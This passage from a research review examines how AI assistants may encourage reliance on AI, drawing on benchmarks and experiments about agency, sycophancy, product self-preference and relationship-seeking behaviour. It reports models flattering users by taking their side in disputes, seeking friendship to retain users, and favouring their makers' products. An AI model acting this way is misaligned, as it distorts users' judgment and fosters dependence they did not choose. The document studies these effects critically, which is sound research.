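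### Supporting people's agency and keeping them talking

Two sets of tests, or benchmarks, measure broader habits that could affect how much people rely on an assistant. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether assistants help people stay in charge of their own decisions. Its six parts test whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. In the constructed reply, these standards would favour asking what the person wants help with before offering to plan their week.

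Sturgeon and colleagues found that assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single score can hide a weakness that matters for advice. More capable models were not consistently better at supporting agency, which means users can't assume that progress in AI will fix the problem by itself.

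DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues also published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the company's own products, sycophancy and *user retention*. User retention here means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user. Across 14 models, the researchers found manipulative behaviour in 48 per cent of cases on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B showed user retention in 97 per cent of the conversations that tested for it.

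These figures come from prompts designed to bring out the behaviour, so they don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. User retention in DarkBench is also narrower than the name suggests. An offer to plan someone's week encourages them to continue, but it isn't a claim of friendship and may simply be helpful. To judge whether it is, researchers would need to know if the offer served something the user wanted to do. Both benchmarks report results for models from 2025 or earlier, and the changes Bo and colleagues found in about 18 months are a reason not to apply those results to current assistants.

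### Where defaults may come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might favour AI. Their training text often associates AI with growth and the future. Preference training may reward answers that sound helpful, ambitious or agreeable, and system prompts describe models as AI assistants. Models also write a growing share of the text that later models learn from, so an initial bias towards AI could grow stronger. They don't test these explanations, but other experiments provide evidence about some of them.

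The most detailed evidence is about brands. Parikh found that models often name one brand when asked for an example and choose another when asked for advice. For instance, they name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but choose Brooks when asked to recommend brands and then pick one. The most common answer changed between the two kinds of question in 26 of the 42 categories. Parikh also examined three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, to find out when these preferences emerge.

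After pretraining alone, one of the three models, Tulu 3 8B, continued the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10. It had apparently learned from internet text which browser people recommend as well as which one is famous. Similarly, a model could learn from articles and advertisements that AI is a good answer to questions about productivity. This inference is reasonable, but the brand experiment doesn't test it.

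In the next stage, the models learned from examples of good answers, which mostly left their choices unchanged. The developers then did preference training using direct preference optimisation, a method in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate preference model. The probability of choosing the recommended brand over the famous one rose during this stage by 24 percentage points in one model, 16 in another and 11 in Tulu. Later training made little further difference.

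The preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for one family of models, the better answer named the recommended brand in response to a relevant request for advice only three times. The models must therefore have learned something more general, which also affected their answers to questions outside shopping. When asked to choose a sauce, one model gave pesto a 5 per cent chance after pretraining, 27 per cent after learning from examples and 67 per cent after preference training.

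Parikh suspects that some of these preferences come from the AI models used to rate training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu. Where GPT-4o and the early version of Tulu favoured different brands, preference training moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14 points. The test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so the comparison is approximate.

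Preference training could therefore plausibly lead an assistant to recommend AI more often, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. A judge that overvalues AI, as all 11 models in the salary experiment did, might pass on that tendency through its ratings of unrelated answers. However, the experiment on brands and everyday choices used three models from one research lab, and its 11- and 24-point shifts in brands don't show how much preference training changes what assistants say about AI.

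Company instructions have the clearest experimental support as a cause of self-preference. When Lehr and colleagues changed one line of the system prompt, the preference appeared, disappeared or switched to a competitor. The line only gave the model an identity, with no instruction to promote anything. The result therefore shows that an ordinary instruction can affect self-preference as a side effect, at least in a word-matching task, but not that companies instruct assistants to recommend AI.

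Commercial interest is harder to test because it could act through any of these routes. A company that earns money from subscriptions or usage has a reason to want people to return, and it chooses the training data, preference training and system prompt, but this doesn't show that it acted on that motive. Anthropic's models might name Claude because the company wanted them to, or because they had learned that they were Claude. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did, which is hard to explain if companies simply train models to sell their products.

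Businesses that don't make models also have an interest in the answers. Flathers and colleagues found that models asked for apps recommended Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases. Both apps are widely downloaded and well funded. The researchers could not tell whether the apps had benefited from efforts to influence what models recommend or just appear often in the training data.

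## When AI is offered as a way to control one's life and emotions

An assistant that plans someone's week may give them more control over it, or may only make them feel that they have more. The constructed reply, which offered people control of their time and feelings, could mean either. It could also mean that the assistant gets people what they want by doing the work for them. Psychologists studied all three long before chatbots existed, and how useful a promise of control is depends on which one it refers to.

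### Feeling in control and being in control

*Perceived control* is a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them, which may differ from their actual influence. If a chatbot draws up a budget for the woman in the earlier example, she may feel in control of her money that evening, though her income, rent and loan haven't changed. That feeling can be useful if it helps her keep to the budget, but it does harm if it leads her to put off ringing the bank.

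The psychologist Ellen Langer used the term *illusion of control* for people's tendency to overestimate their influence over chance events. In one of her 1970s experiments, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted more money for it than people who had been handed one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Chatbot users also make many choices, such as asking for a third version of a plan and picking the best, and this could plausibly make them feel more in control of the outcome than they are.

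People can also overrate how well they are doing after an AI has helped them. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a game with AI help and 100 played without it. Those with help finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the others. When everyone then played alone, the people who had received help had no reliable advantage, yet they rated their own success higher. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (correlation of −0.31). They may have let the AI do the thinking, or weaker players may have relied on it more from the start.

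*Locus of control* is a broader belief about what determines the events in one's life. Julian Rotter published a scale for it in 1966. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, people with an internal locus of control believe that their own behaviour determines events, while people with an external one believe that events are generally outside their control. The scale asks people to choose one statement from each pair. One statement listed in UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)* is that many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck. Using a chatbot is hard to place on this scale, because someone who plans their week with one could credit the planning to themselves or to the chatbot.

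People who feel they have little control may look for it elsewhere. Kay and colleagues tested this idea, called *compensatory control*, in *God and the Government* (2008). In three experiments, lowering people's sense of personal control made them believe more strongly in a controlling God or defend their political system more. In another, casting doubt on the usefulness of such outside systems increased people's illusions of personal control. By the same reasoning, someone whose life feels chaotic might be especially drawn to an assistant that offers order.

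The evidence for this theory is weaker than it first appeared. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), including Kay, repeated the experiment on belief in God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Threatening people's sense of control did not increase their belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less in control believed in such a God more, but Dutch participants who felt this way did not. People who feel powerless may therefore still turn to AI more than others do, but there is little reason to think that a brief loss of control would have the same effect.

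Finally, people can get results through someone else. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this *proxy agency*, or proxy control, and described it as influencing others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on one's behalf. People often do this even when they could act for themselves, because learning a skill takes long hours and using it brings responsibility and stress. But they then miss the practice. Someone whose accountant has filed their tax returns for ten years has ten correct returns but probably couldn't complete the eleventh alone. This is usually a good trade-off for taxes, but a worse one for arguments with a sister, who may call when the person can't consult a chatbot.

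### Managing emotions alone and with help

*Emotion regulation* means influencing which emotions one has, how strong they are, how long they last and how one expresses them. People can do this alone, for example by going for a walk or interpreting an angry message in a less alarming way. They also do it through others. *FRIENDS*, a study of adult friendships, calls this *interpersonal emotion regulation* and describes how people use their social network to meet their emotional needs. It is ordinary to turn to someone else, so asking a chatbot for comfort is not by itself a sign of dependence.

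Help from another person doesn't always work. Ginosar Yaari, Boker Segal and Tamir (2026) report in *Put Your Oxygen Mask on First* that people are less effective at making others feel better when they feel worse themselves. A chatbot doesn't have bad days, and it is available at two in the morning. But a friend may know the sister, remember the last quarrel and point out that the woman had a part in it.

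*Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a theoretical paper, argues that a chatbot can help regulate emotions by validating them or suggesting another way to see a situation. It also warns that people who persistently rely on this may not develop their own strategies. The paper doesn't test that warning, and it notes that researchers know little about the long-term effects.

### Two predictions about a difficult phone call

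Suppose the sister's angry message accuses the woman of leaving her to care for their mother alone. The woman has to phone back that evening and feels anxious, so she opens the chatbot.

Under what can be called the *coaching* prediction, the assistant helps her handle the call herself. It asks what worries her most, and she realises that she is less afraid of the argument than of hearing that she is selfish. It suggests several ways to begin the call. She picks one, puts it into her own words and rings her sister. The call is awkward, but they agree to share the weekends. Because she chose the opening and got through the conversation, she gives herself much of the credit. Before the next difficult call, she asks herself what she is afraid of without needing the chatbot to prompt her.

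The *outsourcing* prediction begins with the same anxiety. She asks what to say, and the assistant reassures her and writes a script. She feels better before she has done anything about the problem. She reads out the script, the call goes well enough, and she credits the assistant. But she hasn't practised working out what she fears or finding the words. When her sister rings without warning the following week, she stumbles, and concludes that she needs the chatbot for conversations like this. She goes back to it with her next difficulty. Some users seem to get stuck in this pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes people who kept returning compulsively after saying they meant to act independently.

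In both cases the woman feels relieved, has a tolerable phone call and thanks the chatbot, so satisfaction ratings can't show which prediction is right. Frequent use can't either, since someone who is learning may return with harder problems. The predictions differ on how well she copes, and how capable she feels, without the assistant.

How she asks may influence which path she takes. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests that hand over a personal judgment, which it calls *oracle* use, from requests for help in making it. In oracle use, the AI may be a *ghost-writer* that writes a finished message to a friend, or a *decision-maker* that picks a course of action. When it helps instead, it may be an *editor* that improves the user's own draft, or a *strategist* that lays out options.

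The researchers used a language model to classify prompts from WildChat and from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. When people wanted help expressing themselves, 56 per cent of requests in WildChat and 52 per cent in ThoughtTrace asked the AI to write for them. When they were choosing what to do, 44 and 45 per cent of requests were for a decision. When they wanted to understand themselves or someone else, or to judge whether something was right, over 90 per cent of requests were for a verdict. For example, people asked what a text message meant and rarely asked for several ways to read it.

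Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 American users had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of an oracle request rose by about 40 per cent a year. Such requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all their messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. Participants underestimated how much they used AI this way, and many were unhappy when they saw the results.

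The rise fits the outsourcing prediction, but it doesn't show that anyone became less able to decide. Models improved greatly over those years, which gave people a better reason to ask for a verdict. The study didn't measure whether people followed the answers. Consulting an oracle can also help people think. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip showed them what they already wanted. People may be less likely to discover what they want when a chatbot gives them a confident, detailed answer.

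### Comfort that builds confidence and comfort that brings people back

The experiment that came closest to testing the two predictions compared different kinds of comfort. In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, Wang (2026) asked 380 adults in Guangzhou, China, to recall a recent upsetting event, such as a disappointment or a misunderstanding. Each participant then had a conversation with a companion built on GPT-5.5, with three turns on each side.

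For half of them, the companion named the emotion, suggested another way to see the event, helped them choose one step to take and stressed that they could manage. For the others, it repeatedly reassured them, stressed that it was always available and encouraged them to come back for comfort. After a three-minute break, everyone read about a new setback and wrote, without AI, how they would handle it.

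Both kinds of conversation improved people's mood by about the same amount. Afterwards, people whose companion had encouraged their own coping felt more able to manage their emotions, by half a point on a seven-point scale, and their mood recovered more during the task without AI. Raters, who didn't know who had had which conversation, also scored their written strategies slightly higher, by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 12. People whose companion had reassured them felt a greater need for the AI, by about one point out of seven, and intended more strongly to rely on it.

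These results show that equally comforting conversations can leave people with different beliefs about whether they need AI. But the reassuring companion told people to return and the other told them they were capable, so people's answers may partly repeat what they had just heard. The writing task is better evidence because it tested what people could do, but the difference there was small. Everyone talked to the AI, so the experiment can't show whether reassurance weakened people's coping or the other approach strengthened it. Wang also measured intentions within a single session and cautions against calling them emotional dependence.

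People's own accounts show both patterns. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed 5,370 posts, with comments, from 11 Reddit communities. They found people using chatbots to process emotions, get guidance and regain a sense of control in difficult situations. One person saw a therapist only every month or two and used AI to vent in between. Another became so absorbed in chatting that their work suffered, then told a favourite AI character to hold them accountable for getting back to work. They said this helped only because they had set the limits themselves.

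Other people described needing the chatbot. One feared being alone again if they lost access to it. A Christian user worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God when prayers seemed to go unanswered. Turning to an AI in God's place resembles the search for outside control in Kay's theory. Huang and colleagues describe the sense of competence people gain from AI as "often provisional and potentially misleading", since it may depend on continued use and may delay professional care.

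The researchers inferred this from what people wrote and did not measure how long the feeling lasted. Four of the 11 communities were devoted to AI companions or characters, and people with strong feelings about chatbots are probably more likely to post there. The study shows that some users experience AI as a source of control and some come to fear losing it, but not how common either is.

### What happened when people followed the advice

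The largest trial of personal advice from a chatbot found that most people acted on the advice, but it brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 2,302 adults who took part were broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

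The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, people discussed a personal problem, and the model's instructions varied in three ways:

- they emphasised safety, or included only minimal safety guidance;
- they asked for specific steps, or for general advice;
- they included the participant's personal details and earlier answers, or left them out.

In the ninth condition, people talked to the model about a hobby or interest. About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done.

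Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The other two changes to the instructions made no reliable difference.

People also followed advice when more was at stake. Another language model rated how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Even when these ratings were high or very high, more than 60 per cent of people followed the advice. Sixty-two per cent of those with the most severe problems did.

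These figures are concerning because checking advice matters more when more is at stake. However, the researchers didn't record whether people checked the advice before following it, nor did they assign people to high or low stakes, and most of the problems were fairly minor.

The well-being score combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of life. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed, and both were roughly back to their starting scores. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. People who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each condition got noticeably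 worse on measures of depression or anxiety, with no sign that discussing a problem made this more likely.

This is mixed evidence for the promise of control. The advice led people to act, but the questionnaires detected no resulting improvement in their lives. The trial doesn't show whether this was coaching or outsourcing, because it didn't test whether people could handle their next problem alone or went back to a chatbot.

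The trial is also limited as evidence about ordinary use. Participants reported their own behaviour and may have exaggerated how much advice they followed. The researchers told them to treat the advice with caution and filtered out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09 per cent of the model's messages. Each person had one conversation with one model, whereas the woman in the example uses her chatbot for months. Because the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one.

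### Evidence that chatbots can help

A trial with a different comparison group did find a benefit. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) tested *overit*, a chatbot for people distressed by a breakup. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom either to use the chatbot for one session, typically about 20 minutes, or only to complete questionnaires.

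The session was closer to coaching than to reassurance. The chatbot asked what had happened, looked for a belief that might be keeping the person distressed, such as "I'm not good enough", and questioned the evidence for it. It then asked "what if" questions to draw out other explanations, and finally had the person describe what they had learned. Because models tend to agree with users, a separate call to the model checked, among other things, whether the conversation had challenged the belief.

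Both groups began with average distress scores of about 35 or 36. After seven days, scores had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had used the chatbot and 3.7 among those who hadn't. After about a month, they were 9.8 and 7.3 points below where they started, so the advantage shrank mainly because the other group continued to improve. Feeling better a few weeks sooner still has some value for a person in distress. However, about a third of participants didn't complete the seven-day follow-up, and they may have differed from those who did.

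This result is compatible with the British trial. Talking to a chatbot about any subject may help more than doing nothing, or *overit*'s structure may have made it more useful than GPT-4o's general advice. Comparing *overit* with an equally long chat about hobbies would help show which. The review *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* cites studies linking older therapeutic chatbots such as Woebot to reductions in anxiety and depression. These programs were built to deliver therapy exercises, so their results may not apply to a general assistant that offers to help someone stay calm.

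### The experiment nobody seems to have done

No published experiment appears to have presented AI as a source of control to only some participants and then measured how much each group relied on it. The nearest one varied how a writing assistant described people's careers. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control*, Fu, Antone and colleagues (2025) asked 462 Americans to write a LinkedIn profile summary. One group wrote without AI. The others received suggestions from GPT-4 in its default style, or in a style emphasising either internal or external control. The researchers measured reliance as the share of characters in the final text that the AI had written.

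Reliance averaged 60 per cent with the default style, 56 per cent with the internal style and 44 per cent with the external one. Emphasising people's own control didn't increase reliance above the default. The low figure for the external style may have little to do with control, because those suggestions were formal and in the third person, while the internal ones were conversational and used "I", as people usually do on LinkedIn. Changes in people's locus of control were tiny, and none of the AI groups differed significantly from the group without AI. The assistant never told anyone that using AI would give them control.

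*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports a different experiment, in which people who saw a description of an AI's values before writing relied on the AI less than people who didn't. Researchers could run a similar experiment to test whether presenting AI as a way to control one's life and emotions also affects reliance.

Participants in such a study would ask an assistant what AI could do for their daily life and randomly receive one of three replies. The first would list tasks such as planning meals and drafting emails. The second would list the same tasks in the same tone and at the same length, but add that using AI for them gives people control over their lives and feelings. The third would make that promise about methods that don't need AI, such as a paper calendar or a talk with a friend, to test whether any mention of control changes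 what people do.

The researchers would then measure perceived control and run an adviser experiment in which some of the AI's advice is wrong. If the promise made people follow wrong advice more often, it would have increased overreliance. Next, participants would face a problem like the phone call, with the option of using the assistant, and then a similar problem without it. If people given the promise about AI used the assistant more and then coped worse alone, that would support the outsourcing prediction. Coping better alone would support coaching. Repeating the tasks some weeks later would show whether the effects last.

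The study might need to be large. Suppose the promise changed how many people follow personal advice by as much as personal details did in the British trial, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. With the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.736 × 0.264 + 0.777 × 0.223) / 0.041² ≈ 1,700

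Three groups would require about 5,100 people, more than twice as many as Luettgau and colleagues recruited. The adviser experiment could use fewer people because each participant makes many decisions.

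## How the wording and manner of an answer change reliance

Researchers don't seem to have tested the promise of control, but they have varied other aspects of how an AI speaks, or what people hear about it beforehand, while keeping the task the same. Such changes can affect how much people like the AI, how much they say they trust it, whether they accept its advice and whether they want to use it again. These outcomes don't always change together. In one experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it persuaded them just as much.

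### Calling the AI caring, a tool or a companion

A short introduction can change what people think of a chatbot. In Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn's (2023) study, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* The researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

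Of the people told that the chatbot cared, 88 per cent believed it, compared with 79 per cent of those told that it had no motives and 44 per cent of those told that it was manipulative. People told that it cared rated its mental health advice more highly, and people who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy. The difference in trust may partly reflect a good opinion of chatbots that some people already had, because that comparison groups people by what they came to believe, not by what they were told.

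The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who thought the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies then became more positive. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. A description can therefore become partly true because people act on it. These findings concern opinions and tone, so they don't show whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice or used it again.

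Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, directly compared presenting language models as tools with presenting them as companions. In November 2024, they showed American adults with no expertise in AI a video of under five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video attributed more of these capacities to the models than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos affected people's trust in the models' output and their feelings about the models, but not their beliefs about the models' minds.

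Nine months later, the researchers repeated the study with 604 people and also had them look up facts using a language model's answers. People who had watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, possibly because knowing roughly how the system works kept them alert.

Telling people a chatbot's goals can have mixed effects. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion chatbot without knowing its conversational goals, then revealed the goals to them. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted to learn that the chatbot had been steering them.

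### Taking the user's side

If the woman in the earlier example asked a sycophantic chatbot whether she was wrong to leave her sister caring for their mother, it would tell her that she did what was right for her. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often models give such replies and how they affect people.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts where readers had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

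The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. The table gives the differences between people who received support and people who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

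| | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew more about these than a short description could convey. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent of people apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50 per cent after an endorsing reply.

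People also preferred the AI that agreed with them. In the experiment on real conflicts, they rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Agreement also shifted people's judgment towards the AI's.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so it is unclear whether endorsement made people more certain, disapproval made them less certain, or both. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant can encourage someone just by not objecting. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, so it is unknown how many went on to apologise or use the AI again.

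In one of the experiments on imagined disputes, half of the replies were warm and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Tone may matter more for factual questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) compares a warm chatbot with a neutral one on such questions. In the other experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but Cheng and colleagues told some people that a person had written them. Those people rated the reply more highly, trusted the writer more and were more willing to return than people who were told an AI had written it. But the reply influenced both groups about equally, so people who sincerely say they don't much trust AI can still be influenced by it.

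Replies had more influence on people who thought their adviser was objective. Participants often called the agreeable AI "objective" or "fair" even when it had only echoed their own view.

### Acting like a friend

An assistant can also present itself as a friend, for example by joking, describing feelings or claiming to have had experiences. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour by degrees. As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, known as activations. The researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that moves these activations towards relationship-seeking behaviour, and added it in different amounts:

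new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is most strongly relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Adjusting λ allows finer control than a written instruction, and users can't easily override it by telling the model to behave differently. In a preliminary test with 297 people, raising λ made the model steadily more relationship-seeking without making its replies noticeably less coherent.

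In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. The table shows how the version and the topic affected people's answers, mostly on scales from 0 to 100. The friendly versions have λ above 0, and the distant ones have λ below 0.

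| | Friendly rather than distant AI | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Found the AI engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Found the AI likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Found the AI helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reported relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Saw the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

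People liked the friendly versions more but didn't find them more useful. The trial measured reliance by asking people whether they followed the AI's advice, used what it told them, or wished between sessions that they could talk to it about a problem. It didn't test whether they accepted wrong answers. The third feature assigned at random, whether the AI could draw on earlier conversations, made little difference to most outcomes.

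Liking and attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the friendly versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. For 23 per cent of participants, this sadness grew over the month while their liking for the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this as a possible sign of developing dependence. They estimate that using a friendly version instead of a distant one raises the share of people who show this pattern by about 4 percentage points.

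People's behaviour at the end gives weaker evidence of attachment. They could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 per cent did. But the rate of goodbyes did not differ reliably on average between the friendly and distant versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

The friendly versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. After a month, people who had used them had no better or worse emotional health, loneliness or social connection than people who had used the distant ones. People who had discussed emotional topics had very slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations) emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

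Making the model friendlier didn't always increase its effect. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased. The median 2025 model behaved like their own model at about λ = 0.28, closer to the peak than to the most extreme setting.

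In *CompanionSim* (2026), American women liked and trusted chatbots less when the chatbots behaved like companions, but this behaviour had no significant effect on men's ratings. One type of behaviour, labelled "user relationship claims", consistently reduced both liking and trust. This may resemble the result at the highest setting in the British trial, where the AI's friendliness started to put people off.

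### Admitting uncertainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that language models systematically fail to express uncertainty, which can lead people to rely on wrong answers.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps for an AI to admit doubt. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers called "AI system A". The answers dated from July 2023, and half were wrong. One group saw them without any expression of doubt. For the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

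| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

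First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were small enough to be due to chance. The group without AI did best because the AI was often wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that AI search generally makes people less accurate.

Accuracy improved, so the extra rejections must have been mostly of wrong answers, because when an AI is wrong half the time on yes-or-no questions, rejecting its answers at random introduces as many errors as it corrects. The researchers' exploratory analysis also points to less overreliance. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so these didn't show people where the errors were. The hedges may have worked by prompting people to check. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34.1 per cent of the hedged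 answers and 23.0 per cent of the others.

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, though they didn't change how trustworthy people thought it was. This is a problem for companies, because the wording that most improved people's answers also made the product least appealing.

Later work suggests that the form of the warning matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people eight medical questions and gave them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words shaded red. A comparison group saw no information about uncertainty.

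Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram didn't increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less on their own, such as by searching the internet or following links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People may have treated the detailed displays as a substitute for checking. But Villavicencio and colleagues estimated and displayed uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the amount of detail may not be the only cause.

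### Advice that reads better than Reddit's

People may also come back to an AI because they like the advice itself. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with highly rated replies from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit community about self-discipline. The researchers recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, therapists and personal trainers. Each of 50 posts had four unlabelled replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

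Raters preferred both models' replies to the top-voted human comment. They found the models' replies more supportive and respectful, the study's measure of warmth, and were more willing to seek advice from the same source again. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost every measure, although raters thought GPT-5 was a little less concerned with pleasing the person. Raters were more likely to think a reply was AI-generated when it came from a model, but they still preferred the models' replies.

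Unlike the other experiments, this one compared replies with different content, so it can't show how much warmth mattered. Length may have mattered too. In a follow-up with 25 of the posts, the top-voted comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. When a model edited the human comments without feedback, they grew to 317 words on average, and a new group of raters ranked them best overall. When the model edited the same comments using feedback from the first group of raters, they averaged 120 words and ranked last.

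The raters were also judging advice given to a stranger, and they only said whether they would ask again. Because the replies had no labels, the results may overstate how willing people are to return to a source they know is an AI. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, believing that a reply came from a person made people more willing to return.

Kumar and colleagues also asked 148 students whether they would choose a standard chatbot such as ChatGPT, a structured coach or a warm friend for advice on a personal problem. Only a minority chose the coach, and students who trusted AI more tended to prefer the friend. In Wang's experiment, people felt less need for AI after using a companion that encouraged their own coping than after using one that reassured them. People may therefore avoid the kind of assistant that would leave them most able to manage without it.

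### What an answer that promotes AI might do

None of these experiments tested an answer that recommends AI. But the constructed reply, which promised control over time and feelings, combines several of the features they varied, so their results suggest some of its likely effects.

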